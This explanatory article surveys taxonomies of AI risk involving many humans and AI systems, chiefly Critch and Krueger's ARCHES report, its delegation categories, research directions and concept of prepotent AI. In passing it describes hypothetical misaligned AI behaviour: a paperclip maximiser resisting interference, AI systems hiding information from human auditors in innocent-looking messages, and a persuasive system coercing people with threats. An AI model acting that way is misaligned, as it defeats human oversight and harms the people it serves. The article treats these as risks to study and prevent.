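# Taxonomies of risk from multiple humans and multiple AI systems before 2025

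## How AI risks were sorted before 2020, and what was missing

A taxonomy of AI risk sorts the ways in which artificial intelligence could do harm, so that people who work on prevention can see what they have covered and what they have overlooked. Researchers drew up several in the 2010s, when most technical work on AI safety concerned a single machine that fails to do what its user wants. Between 2020 and 2023, a few authors started from the problem of alignment and tried to sort the dangers that arise when many people use many AI systems and the systems affect one another.

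### One system, one person

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) defines *AI alignment* as the problem of getting an AI system to behave in accordance with the values of whoever it serves, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, gives almost the same list. Both definitions relate one system to one entity, and they treat humanity as a single entity.

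The problem is hard even with a single customer. Burden et al. retell the philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known illustration, in which a superintelligent machine is told to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who tries to interfere, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. The machine is pursuing exactly the bad objective that its makers gave it.

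Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed a remedy in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He restates its three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. The mathematical version is the *assistance game*. The simplest case has one human and one robot. The human knows the reward function, a rule that scores each outcome by how much the human likes it. The robot must maximise this function without knowing it. It begins with a probability for each reward function the human might have and revises those probabilities as the two interact. Such a robot has no incentive to stop the human from switching it off, roughly because if the human reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the robot was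 about to do something unwanted.

In a passage of the book that *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) quotes, Russell also offers this pair as a model of the relationship between the human race and its machines, "each construed monolithically". In this model, all of humanity is one party and all of its machines are the other.

The device has some merit because hardly anyone wants human extinction, so for that one outcome "what humans want" has a fairly clear meaning. Critch and Krueger also grant that making a system do what even one human wants remains difficult in many domains. Russell himself looked beyond the single pair in *If We Succeed* (2022), which lists several humans and several robots as variations on the assistance game and counts among the open problems how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person. A year later, in *TASRA*, he and Critch call the monolithic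 view "not enough".

### Two obedient machines and one well

A small example shows why aligning each AI system with its owner is not enough. Two neighbours, A and B, water their lawns from a shared well. Each buys an automatic sprinkler controller and tells it to produce the best lawn it can for its owner. Suppose each controller is perfectly aligned with its owner and can water lightly or heavily. The well lasts all summer if both water lightly, but runs low by August if both water heavily. If only one waters heavily, that neighbour gets a splendid lawn and the other gets a poor one.

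In each cell of the table, the first number is how well A does and the second is how well B does. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | B waters lightly | B waters heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **A waters lightly** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A waters heavily** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A *game* is a situation like this one, in which two or more agents make decisions and the result for each depends on what the others do. If B waters lightly, A gets 4 from heavy watering and 3 from light. If B waters heavily, A gets 2 from heavy watering and 1 from light. Heavy watering is better for A either way, and the same reasoning holds for B. Both controllers therefore water heavily and each neighbour gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had watered lightly.

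That outcome is an *equilibrium*, meaning that no party can do better by changing only its own choice. Light watering on both sides is not an equilibrium, because either controller could raise its owner's score from 3 to 4 by switching. A game with this ordering of payoffs is called a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, after a story about two prisoners who are questioned separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both would serve less time if both kept silent than if both informed.

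The neighbours are in a *mixed-motive situation*, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both prefer 3, 3 to 2, 2, but each one's favourite cell is the other's worst. In chess, the players' interests conflict completely, because whatever one gains the other loses. The robot and the human in the basic assistance game have no conflict of interest, since the robot's payoff is the human's payoff.

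Better alignment does not help here. A cleverer controller with a more accurate model of its owner's wishes would reach the bad cell sooner, unless its owner cared about the neighbour's lawn, which would change the numbers in the table. A water meter with a fine attached would also change them, and so might the prospect of living next door to each other for many more summers. These remedies all change the relation between the neighbours, not the relation between owner and machine.

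Under the monolithic device, A and B count as one party, and we add the two numbers in each cell. The totals are 6 if both water lightly, 5 if only one waters heavily, and 4 if both do. A single machine serving this merged owner therefore chooses light watering on both sides. The difficulty disappears because the merger assumes that A and B have no separate interests.

Aligning a machine with several people raises problems that aligning it with one person does not. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger et al., 2020) studies a robot that maximises the aggregate of several people's utilities while each person pursues their own, which makes the game "no longer fully cooperative". For example, if two neighbours share a controller that gives more water to whoever seems to need it more, each has a reason to exaggerate, and a method that learns preferences by assuming honest behaviour will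 learn the wrong ones. The controller also has to compare the neighbours' utilities, and economists and moral philosophers have long argued over whether a utility of 3 for one person means the same as a 3 for another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes and criticises the conventional view that alignment with one person means matching that person's preferences, and alignment with many means aggregating theirs.

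### Sorting by cause and timing

One of the most influential classifications of AI risk before 2020 came from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies AI systems by how they became dangerous, using a matrix of eight cells. One side gives the timing, before or after deployment. The other gives the cause: somebody's purpose, somebody's mistake, the system's environment, or the system itself, which he labels "Independently". His examples range from the mundane to the very speculative.

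| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | An insider sabotages the code or supplies unsafe training data | A hacker flips a sign in the objective, and a system for curing cancer maximises the number of cases |
| By mistake | Designers leave bugs in the code or give the system goals at odds with human values | The system mishears a command, or a user issues a foolish one |
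| Environment | People obtain a complete system from an unknown source, such as an extraterrestrial signal | A cosmic ray flips the one bit on which the system's friendliness depends |
| Independently | A "seed" system that improves itself acquires goals of its own | A superhuman system passes every test for years and then takes over |

Yampolskiy was most interested in the first row. He considered AI made malevolent on purpose the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against, because a malicious designer can also build in every other kind of fault.

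The dry well doesn't fit naturally into this matrix. Nobody intended it, neither controller contains an error, and neither modified itself, so it has no internal cause in Yampolskiy's sense. That leaves the environment column, which he describes as miscellaneous. This column could be stretched to treat each controller as part of the other's surroundings, but that would group the controllers with cosmic rays and omit the fact that each is responding sensibly to the other.

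Critch and Russell argue that Yampolskiy's taxonomy is not exhaustive because it presumes a unified intention among the creators of a particular system. When several systems built with different objectives are involved, there may be no "creator's intent" against which to classify the harm. The criticism is fair for the first two columns (their summary of Yampolskiy omits the fourth). Yampolskiy did consider groups, but only in one sentence in the cell for self-improving systems after deployment, where he remarks that AIs working together may become dangerous even if each of them is safe.

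In another example, Yampolskiy imagines an AI that the Islamic State correctly designs to enforce Sharia law and a Western AI that correctly enforces liberal democracy. Each side would consider the other's AI malevolent. He classifies both as mistakes made before deployment, although by his own description neither AI is faulty. The example describes a conflict between two groups of people, and his taxonomy had no category for such conflicts.

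*The AI risk repository* (2024), a large database of published AI risks, still used Yampolskiy's taxonomy as its starting point for sorting risks by cause, citing its simplicity and clear definitions. The matrix works well for cases with an identifiable culprit, such as a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain. That case falls under risks caused on purpose, after deployment.

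### Accident, misuse and structure

By the end of the decade, many discussions of AI policy used a simpler division between *misuse* (people use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean harm) and *accident* (the system behaves in ways nobody intended). In the Lawfare article *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division misses a great deal. They added a third term, *structure*, for the environment and incentives within which people build and use a technology.

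They distinguish misuse, accidents and structural risks by asking whose behaviour would have to change. In misuse it is the malicious individual's, and in an accident the careless engineer's. In a structural case, changing any one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. This is a matter of degree, since one neighbour who draws less from a shared well saves some water if two people use it, but hardly any if two hundred do.

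Their historical example is the railway system of 1914. According to one prominent account of the origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which helped cause a war that many of them saw as defensive. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. But the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, so neither of the older categories would have covered the danger.

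On this account, AI and the structure around it can each affect the other. For example, if AI lets one state process data well enough to track another's missile submarines, the second state may feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting. An accident in early 2018 shows the influence of structure on AI. An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly considering closing the unit.

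The Uber case is persuasive, but it also shows that the three categories overlap, because it was an accident with structural causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe allow for this overlap by describing a structural "perspective" that complements the other two, but later readers often took structure as a third category of risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that one could reserve the term for risks in which structural causes are especially important, though its boundaries would then be vague. The line between accident and misuse is also unclear. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader takes the post's point to be that much of the danger may come from negligence, which is neither intended nor quite accidental. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes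 accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

By 2019 there was a name for harm without a single culprit, structural risk, and the dry well is an example of it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe divided structural risk only by the two directions of influence. They grouped together fear of a first strike, monopoly, the displacement of workers and the erosion of privacy, though these call for different treatment. Reassurance solves the problem of a state that would strike only out of fear of being struck, since that state can stand down once it is sure of the other side's restraint. Reassurance doesn't protect the well, because a neighbour who is sure of the other's restraint has the best opportunity to water heavily.

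### Situations, harms and research problems

The works that followed tried to fill this gap. They often combine three kinds of classification in the same document, and are easier to compare if these are kept separate. A *taxonomy of situations* sorts arrangements of people and machines before anything has gone wrong. In the well example, the situation is two people with one machine each, which is ordinary and usually harmless. A *taxonomy of harms* sorts bad outcomes by how they came about or who is responsible for them. In the same example, the well ran dry and no one was in charge of it. A *map of research problems* sorts possible research, such as how two controllers might agree to water lightly and check that the other is keeping the agreement.

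A taxonomy of harms is inadequate if it has no place for the dry well, but a research map may reasonably leave the well out because a meter would fix the problem without new science. Reading one kind of scheme as another is also a mistake, since a problem that belongs to research on one person and one machine can still cause harm involving more than one of either. Yampolskiy sorted harms by their causes, as did Zwetsloot and Dafoe, and neither scheme used the number of parties.

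In *ARCHES* (2020), Critch and Krueger distinguish four kinds of delegation by the number of humans and AI systems involved, classify routes to human extinction, and lay out twenty-nine research directions. Jesse Clifton's research agenda, from the same year, concerns conflict between AI systems that act for different parties. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, published by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, also in 2020, maps research on how people and machines could cooperate better. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell sort harms that reach a whole society, using a tree of yes-or-no questions about who is accountable. In a 2025 report on risks from multiple AI agents, Lewis Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents fight, fail to coordinate, or cooperate where nobody wants them to.

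## The 2020 taxonomy by number of humans and AI systems

Critch and Krueger use *delegation* to mean humans handing responsibility for a task to AI systems. They label its four kinds with the number of humans first, so "single/multi" means one human and several AI systems.

A manager called Dana gives a scheduling program access to her calendar and asks it to plan her week. This is *single/single* delegation, so any problems arise between her and the program. The program may misread what she means by "urgent", or keep booking meetings after she has told it to stop.

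If Dana runs three AI assistants, one for clients, one for staff and one for travel, the delegation is *single/multi*. Each assistant may do its own job properly and Dana may still be double-booked, because the client assistant and the staff assistant can both find the same free hour at two o'clock and fill it. This can happen even though all three serve one person's wishes, because no assistant has complete information.

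In *multi/single* delegation, Dana and three other department heads share one AI assistant, which allots the only large meeting room. The assistant has all the relevant information, but somebody has to decide how much weight to give each of the four heads' wishes.

In *multi/multi* delegation, Dana's firm and its competitors each have an assistant, and all the assistants try to book the same few hours with the same customers. If each assistant books early and provisionally, the customers' calendars fill with appointments that nobody means to keep, and every firm finds it harder to get a meeting. The two neighbours who each have a sprinkler controller also belong in this cell.

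Critch began using the labels before *ARCHES*, in a 2018 course on AI safety that he taught at Berkeley, because his students kept switching from one kind of scenario to another without noticing. He recalls this in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, where he also defends several choices that he and Krueger had made.

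### Why delegation and not alignment

One of those choices was to organise everything around delegation when most of the field spoke of alignment. Critch and Krueger regard alignment with one person as the first and simplest thing to get right, but they argue that the word becomes unclear as the number of people or systems grows. It is hard to say what "aligned with four department heads" means if the four disagree. "A set of aligned systems" could mean that each system is aligned with its own user or that the systems together are aligned with all the users. Each sprinkler controller is aligned with its own user, but together the controllers are not aligned with all the users. Delegation has a clear meaning for any number of people and systems. A board of directors can delegate to a whole staff through a chief executive without first working out what it would mean for the staff to share the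 board's values.

They also wanted arguments that would hold whether or not AI systems have beliefs, desires or a point of view. The term "delegation" implies that people are the ones who act, and that they stay accountable for what they hand over.

Critch went further in the Future of Life Institute interview, where he said that the idea of multi/multi alignment almost makes no sense to him. Some people would accept a one per cent chance of dying in exchange for a doubled lifespan, while others would be frightened by the offer, so he found it unclear what "their values" would refer to. The interviewer, Lucas Perry, objected that failures among many parties also sounded to him like alignment problems, but ones that commerce doesn't solve. Critch conceded that "alignment" could mean that AI technology as a whole is good for humanity as a whole, but he thought hardly anyone used the word that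 way. He said that when people are asked to write down the alignment problem, they write one utility function for the human and one for the AI.

To that extent the disagreement is about a word, but it also has a practical side. People working to align AI with human values have to address the question of whose values, which Critch considered an important and long debate. Work on preventing human extinction can go ahead without settling it.

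The term "delegation" covers only the people who hand over a task, not those who merely live with the consequences. Suppose a third neighbour draws from the same well with a bucket. She has delegated nothing, so adding her changes neither number in the label, even though she may be the one who runs short of water. Critch and Krueger do not strictly follow their own definition. One of their multi/multi research directions is about letting outsiders inspect a company's AI system, and they call those outsiders stakeholders. This is sensible, but it means the first number sometimes counts the people who use the systems and sometimes everyone with an interest in them.

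### Counting people and counting machines

The labels are only as clear as the rules for counting humans and AI systems. On the human side, a single stakeholder is either one person or an institution united and organised enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Dana's firm counts as one stakeholder if its instructions are consistent. If the sales department wants the calendar full, the legal department wants certain meetings stopped, and both can give the assistants orders, it is hard to count the firm as one.

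Critch and Krueger leave how unified a group must be to count as a single stakeholder as an open research question. Whether a group qualifies can also change without anybody joining or leaving, since founders who agreed when their product was weak may disagree once it is powerful. Appointing a spokesperson does not by itself make a group a single stakeholder. A system that takes orders from a committee's delegate may still need to model the committee, including which members have the most influence, to work out what her orders mean.

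The taxonomy counts AI systems by *operational separation*. They count as several when they run on physically or virtually separate units, and each unit has high-bandwidth connections among its own sensors, processors and actuators (the parts that act on the world) but only low-bandwidth connections to the other units. Dana's three assistants are three systems if each works from its own data and occasionally sends the others a short message. If they all read and write one shared memory many times a second, they are better described as one system with three jobs.

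Treating the whole fleet as one agent to be aligned with Dana would hide the problems worth studying, such as how much freedom each unit should have and how to divide the work, though it would be simpler. A standard mathematical model for these problems is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. In this model, the world is in some state, which changes step by step. Each unit observes only part of that state and chooses an action based on what it has observed. Together, the actions influence the next state and earn one reward, which all the units share. In Dana's case, a double booking lowers the shared reward, and neither assistant can predict it from its own observations. One remedy within the model is to add a coordinator, a unit that can only send messages to the others.

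The agents in a Dec-POMDP share a reward, so they may have trouble coordinating but have no conflict of interest. The model does not fit assistants that work for rival firms, because each firm has its own reward.

The rule for machines also has hard cases, because bandwidth is a matter of degree and Critch and Krueger give no threshold between high and low. The count also depends on scale. The processors in one building look like a single system when we compare the links between them with a cable across an ocean, but like many systems when we compare those links with the wiring inside one chip. Critch and Krueger accept that both descriptions may be useful. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch says that one can think of all the self-driving cars in the world as one big system with many builders.

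Identical copies are also hard to count. If four rival firms buy the same assistant, there are four systems by the bandwidth test, but copies in similar positions will tend to make the same choice. A copy that took this into account would evaluate the result of all four booking provisionally, and might hold back when a program that treated its choice as independent would book. Copies that differ slightly are even harder to count, and Critch and Krueger suggest that sameness may then have to be a matter of degree.

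The two rules also use different criteria, since people who agree with one another count as one stakeholder, but machines with the same goal count as several unless broad communication channels connect them. A plausible reason is that the number of humans is meant to show whether interests can conflict, and the number of machines whether information has to pass between them.

### Twenty-nine research directions

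In each of the four cells, people need three abilities. *Comprehension* is understanding how a system works and what it will do. *Instruction* is conveying to the system what it should do. *Control* is keeping or regaining command of the situation when comprehension and instruction have failed, for instance by shutting the system down or dismantling it. Dana needs to know that her assistant treats certain meetings as movable, and she needs to be able to tell it that Fridays are off limits and to cut off its access to her calendar. Critch and Krueger allow that unplugging a machine can be seen as another instruction, enforced by the laws of physics, but they keep control separate because its purpose is to override every other channel.

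Four kinds of delegation and three abilities make twelve boxes. The research directions are spread over them very unevenly.

| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single/single** | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| **Single/multi** | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| **Multi/single** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| **Multi/multi** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | 11 | 11 | 7 | 29 |

The single/single directions include familiar topics such as transparency and the learning of preferences. One that bears on Dana's case is the search for general methods of shutdown and *handoff*. In a handoff somebody else takes over the task, as when one air-traffic centre passes an aircraft to the next. A safe handoff leaves things in a state from which a person can carry on. One real precedent is Electric Elves, a scheduling program that arranged meetings, ordered meals and found speakers for a group of researchers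 at the University of Southern California for six months. To settle who should make a decision, the program weighed how good each candidate's decision was likely to be, how likely that candidate was to respond in time, and how much harm the delay would do. It could also change the arrangements to allow more time for a decision, although the change had its own disadvantages.

Critch and Krueger warn that a method that works well for one AI system and one person may not work with more of either. For example, a self-driving car can pass control to its only driver, but if an automated air-traffic system passes control to a roomful of human controllers, they first have to sort out who is taking which aircraft.

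One research direction under single/multi concerns the messages that AI systems send each other. People will want to audit these messages, as they audit a company's correspondence. One proposal is to have a person occasionally read a message during training and penalise the sending system heavily for unintelligible ones. However, this training rewards messages that satisfy the reader, even when they don't inform her. The systems could also learn to hide information in innocent-looking text.

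Single/multi control is the one category where Critch and Krueger could name problems but no research that someone might start on. A shutdown procedure that is safe for each machine may be unsafe for all of them at once, just as a hospital can cope when one doctor is out sick but not when all of them are. Shutting down only some of the machines may also be unsafe, because the rest may carry on as normal when they shouldn't, like a pilot taking off after the air-traffic controllers have stopped work. For example, Dana might switch off her fleet and find that the travel assistant is still buying tickets for cancelled meetings.

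Multi/single research includes searching for plans that people will carry out together even though they still disagree. Suppose two department heads both want the large room next week. One is 80 per cent sure that an important client will visit, while the other thinks the chance is 20 per cent. A coin toss would give each a one-half chance of getting the room. Their shared assistant instead proposes to give the room to the first if the client comes and to the second if the client stays away. Because they disagree about the client, each now expects to get the room with a probability of 0.8, and both prefer this plan to the coin toss. No other plan would look better to one of them without looking worse to the other, a property that economists call Pareto optimality, here judged by each person's own beliefs. In 2017, Critch and Stuart Russell worked out the form such plans must take when an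 assistant has to act over many steps.

One drawback, Critch and Krueger point out, is that people who can get things done without settling who is right have less reason to find out. Two research directions in the multi/single cell are also in tension. One would let a committee discuss its AI system in private, so that a member who wants to shut it down can say so without the system detecting it. The other would have the system model the committee's deliberations to serve the committee better.

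The two neighbours can also illustrate multi/multi delegation. Suppose that before the summer each writes a program to run the sprinkler, and that each program can read the other's code before it acts. One neighbour submits a program that waters lightly if the other program is identical to it and heavily otherwise. If the second neighbour submits the same program, both lawns get light watering and each neighbour scores 3. A neighbour who switches to a different program will face heavy watering and score at most 2, so neither has a reason to switch. Game theorists call this a *program equilibrium*. In the ordinary version of the game, light watering on both sides was not an equilibrium.

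The cooperation in this example is fragile, because a difference of one comma between the programs would end it. Critch showed in 2019 that programs with different texts can also cooperate if each tries to prove that the other will. Because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic, they don't get stuck in an endless loop of reasoning about each other's reasoning.

People have no source code to show, are slower than software, and may make worse decisions. Machines that can check one another's code might therefore come to deal only with each other, and the twenty-ninth direction is to find arrangements that would prevent this. Critch and Krueger sketch a definition involving a human H, a program P that models how H makes decisions, and an AI system Q. The arrangement is *human-compatible* if P and Q are in a program equilibrium and P's play against Q is an excellent prediction of H's. Finding a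 suitable P is the hard part, because a program that reaches an equilibrium with Q might have to be very unlike a person.

Only four of the twenty-nine directions are multi/multi, even though the work urges readers to prepare for that case, and twenty involve a single human stakeholder. This is partly because Critch and Krueger place each direction in the earliest category where it is useful. Research on one cell tends to help the cells with more humans or AI systems, and research on comprehension tends to help instruction and then control. For example, they place the study of how agents behave when they can read each other's code under single/single control, although the twenty-ninth direction depends on it.

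The list is also a poor guide to what its authors thought most urgent, since they say they argue for no ranking. When Perry called it a research agenda in the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch replied that it was a survey, a view rather than a plan. Perry then read out a sentence from page 33 that describes it as a very coarse, very long-term agenda, and Critch conceded the point. Critch himself planned to work mostly on the multi-agent parts.

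Even so, the filing rule cannot explain all of the imbalance. The single/single cell also had far more earlier work to build on, and the multi/multi directions are less like ordinary computer science. One, which would have AI systems learn the unwritten social contract among people, businesses and states, borrows its central idea from political philosophy. The table is probably best read as a record of how well formed the questions were in 2020. Readers at the time may have found the classification more useful than the list. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, summarised only the classification, partly to save space.

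### How one pair becomes many

Critch and Krueger claim that even if the world begins outside the multi/multi cell, it will not stay outside for long. They call this the *multiplicity thesis*. Soon after somebody finds a way for one stakeholder to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will probably be incentives for more stakeholders to share control of it, for its makers or others to reproduce its abilities, or both.

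The taxonomy describes four pathways, two that add people and two that add AI systems. First, outsiders will want to own or steer a system with so much influence. Second, its makers may disagree about how to use it, particularly if they never discussed this because they didn't quite expect to succeed. Third, the makers can earn money by selling copies. Fourth, rival research groups that see what the system can do have commercial and intellectual reasons to build their own.

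The multiplicity thesis is about incentives, which can fail. An owner might keep the system secret or use it to stop anyone else from building another. Critch discusses the second possibility in the Future of Life Institute interview because some people take the thesis as a reason to make the first system powerful enough to prevent all others. He grants that the logic is valid but calls the politics crazy. A laboratory that announces a plan to take over the world to save it will alienate everyone whose help it needs, and if ten laboratories have the same plan, one of them may wrongly believe that it is ready. This is a reason not to attempt the plan, but it does not show that nobody will try or that an attempt would fail, so the thesis remains a forecast about the likely case.

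If the forecast is right, progress on single/single delegation can do harm. Critch and Krueger describe a scenario in which researchers make a breakthrough in it while multi/multi delegation is still poorly understood. Companies then release several AI systems, each of which serves a different customer well. The systems immediately begin to affect one another, though nobody has designed them to interact.

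The 2020 paper distinguishes *research benefits* from *deployment benefits* because the same research has both helped and done harm. Research on one AI system and one user helps people study many of each. In the interview, Critch compared this to understanding clay before planning a house made of it. The harm comes from putting the results on the market before the research on many systems and users is done. Society usually learns from premature releases by living through them, which does not work if the first mistake kills everyone.

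In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch explains this in terms of timing. He argues that nobody can sell a powerful AI system that will not do what its user wants, so such systems will leave the laboratory as soon as researchers solve single/single alignment for them. By then it will be too late to start on the multi/multi problems. He notes the irony that alignment researchers had long complained that progress in capabilities left them too little time, and he was now making the same complaint about progress in alignment.

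The argument is good but incomplete, because it treats alignment as something that a product either has or lacks. A product only has to be aligned well enough to sell. Companies have sold recommendation systems for years while critics argued over whether those systems serve their users. Critch's warning applies to work that makes a system good enough to sell, since that work speeds up its release. It applies much less to work that makes an already saleable system more faithful to its user, or that catches failures customers would not notice, because such work need not speed up release.

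### Could people with good assistants simply coordinate?

If every firm's assistant does what its firm wants, the firms could agree to limit provisional bookings, just as firms and governments made agreements before AI existed. On what Critch and Krueger call the optimistic view, people will manage by such non-technical means, so solving multi/multi delegation beforehand is not a pressing need. The evidence is that people have done so before. Scientists discovered in 1973 that chlorofluorocarbons, a family of industrial chemicals, damage the ozone layer, and by 1987 countries had agreed to stop producing them in a treaty called the Montreal Protocol. The engineers who maintain the internet's basic protocols work by rough consensus, without a formal hierarchy.

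Critch and Krueger support the pessimistic view with two historical examples: the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to the trading programs of competing firms, and the First World War, in which generals used outdated tactics against machine guns and mustard gas. They also ask readers to imagine that ten years from now half of humanity can think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly. But if the faster thinkers sped up polluting industries more than others, or saw new chances to seize power, the result could be a disaster even though no individual mind had malfunctioned. Giving everyone a powerful and obedient AI system might have a similar effect.

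These cases don't settle much, since either side can keep collecting them, so it is more useful to ask what ordinary coordination requires. To save their well, the neighbours needed somebody to notice in time that the water was falling, a meter they both trusted, and someone with the authority to collect fines. Good assistants would help with noticing the problem and perhaps with designing the meter, but they don't provide the authority. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch gives the example of a peace treaty between the self-driving cars of two rival companies, Uber and Waymo. A country can impose such a treaty by making it a condition for using the roads, but nobody can impose one between countries. Assistants that act faster than people may also use up the time available for coordination. Fourteen years from discovery to treaty is quick for diplomacy but far too slow for anything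 that happens at the speed of trading software.

A bolder version of the objection proposes building a superintelligent AI system, aligning it with its maker, and asking it how society should be organised. Critch calls this mathematically valid too, but does not expect it to happen, because as any institution came close to building such a system, the others would become alarmed and race to be the one whose values it serves. This is a fair reply to a plan with one system serving one maker, but it is much weaker against the modest version, in which many parties use good advisers to negotiate. The case against that version rests on speed and the lack of an authority, and how serious those problems are depends on the domain.

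Critch and Krueger argue for a "precautionary view", that it is wise to think in technical detail about multi/multi delegation before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers. They present this as a value judgement and do not predict which view will prove right. They also remark that pessimism is most useful when it helps prevent the predicted outcome. The precautionary view is hard to disagree with because nearly every problem deserves some thought in advance, but for the same reason it settles little. It includes no estimate of how many researchers should move from single/single to multi/multi delegation.

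Critch ranked the research areas on commercial grounds in the Future of Life Institute interview. He expected companies to work on robustness and single/single alignment because their products would be worthless without them. Transparency was not yet profitable in 2020, but he expected it to be within about ten years. He thought problems that were both difficult and unprofitable would stay neglected, above all cooperation between systems that belong to different parties. He would therefore advise a researcher undecided between robustness and transparency to choose transparency, and one undecided between transparency and problems with many stakeholders to choose the latter. He did not say that single/single alignment was easy, and he expected it to occupy many thousands of careers.

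This argument is better than the historical analogies because it explains why one set of problems would be expected to go unsolved while another attracts money. Its weakness is that companies fix the faults that buyers notice and resent, so the market may neglect some single/single problems just as much. An example is a system that pleases its user every day but fails her once, badly, in a situation nobody tested.

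Engineers can make AI systems easier or harder to share, so coordination need not be left entirely to diplomats or to the machines. Critch compares this to Google Docs, where writers can see each other's cursors and so avoid editing the same sentence at once. Critch and Krueger hope that systems built for joint control would reduce the pressure to race, since a government or company with a share in the leading system has less need to build its own. The simplest version is a program that runs only after several people have entered their passwords. Even then, designers must decide whether a shutdown should need everyone's consent or whether any one of those people should be able to order it.

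Critch and Krueger also hope that shared control would encourage caution. In Critch's example, one member of a committee would risk a great deal for anti-ageing research and another for space travel. Neither cares about the other's project, and both want humanity to survive, so the committee refuses both risks. But it might accept both if the two members trade votes. The hope is more plausible when each member has a veto and little to bargain with. Critch and Krueger list several ways joint control can go wrong, including collusion against outsiders and groupthink among people who have come to see themselves as one team. They add that in a larger committee, each member may assume that someone else is watching the risk that worries them all.

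## The routes to catastrophe in the same 2020 report

Critch and Krueger also classified the mistakes that could lead to the deployment of an AI technology that humanity cannot survive. This second classification is easy to confuse with their four kinds of delegation, though delegation is an everyday arrangement that usually does no harm. The routes to disaster are distinguished by what the developers knew and intended, whereas the kinds of delegation are distinguished by how many people the AI systems act for. These can be different people, since a single team of developers might build an assistant that goes on to serve ten thousand rival firms.

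### Prepotent and misaligned AI

Critch and Krueger call an AI technology *prepotent* if it meets two conditions. Deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and no group of people could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone alive suddenly agreed to try. A technology still counts as prepotent if people can steer the transformation but not stop or reverse it.

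A technology can meet the first condition without the second. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch imagines a robot that goes door to door selling very cheap solar panels. It might end the use of fossil fuels and change the relations between states, but people could stop it by not answering the door.

Critch and Krueger describe three abilities that might make AI prepotent. A system that outdid the world's scientists and engineers could expand its industry in ways people could not resist. A system that copied itself fast enough could use up the Earth's resources before anyone responded, much as a virus can kill a far more intelligent animal. A system with great social skill could persuade nations to hand over control of their resources. None of these requires *superintelligence*, Bostrom's term for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.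 In *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020), the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Critch worked, therefore described prepotence as a weaker property than superintelligence and likely to come first.

The socially skilled system does not quite fit the definition of prepotent. Critch imagines it breaking up every attempt at resistance with whispered threats and offers. People might well stop it if they agreed to do so and kept to their agreement. The system is therefore prepotent only if being unable to keep the agreement counts as being unable to stop the system.

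Critch and Krueger call a prepotent AI technology *misaligned* if humanity could not survive its deployment. They chose this threshold because nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, whatever else people disagree about. Critch said in the Future of Life Institute interview that he would have preferred "unsurvivable", since "misaligned" brings in a value judgement, but some early readers liked "misaligned" better.

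"Deployment" includes the moment when a system already in use becomes prepotent or impossible to survive, so the definition covers some slow disasters. Suppose many companies' AI systems pollute the air a little more each year, and governments could stop them but keep failing to agree. The technology is not yet prepotent, because people acting together could still stop it. It becomes misaligned and prepotent if the damage passes the point where nothing can save humanity. An extinction that people could have prevented right up to the end falls outside the definition. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that this possibility may be very important, but they set it aside.

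### The human fragility argument

People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and a narrow range of temperatures and air pressures, while machines already work under the ocean and on Mars. A technology that transforms the whole planet could push any one of these conditions out of range, and if it is prepotent, nobody can reverse the change. Each route to extinction is unlikely, but there are a great many of them. Critch and Krueger conclude that prepotent AI would probably be fatal without an effort to make it safe, just as a randomly chosen planet would probably be fatal to live on. They call this the *human fragility argument*.

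Developers don't choose AI systems at random, however. They look for systems that people find useful, so they have reason to reject ones that would make the air unbreathable. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, but they don't say how much would be enough. They cite the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory of "normal accidents" holds that complex, tightly coupled systems should be expected to fail catastrophically. They also cite research on organisations that have run hazardous systems for decades without incident. Their argument is therefore convincing for careless projects, but it doesn't establish how likely a careful project is to end in catastrophe.

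In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch advises against ever building prepotent AI, even with good intentions. While people keep control, they can notice that something is going wrong and gradually correct it, as they still might with climate change.

### Four questions about the developers

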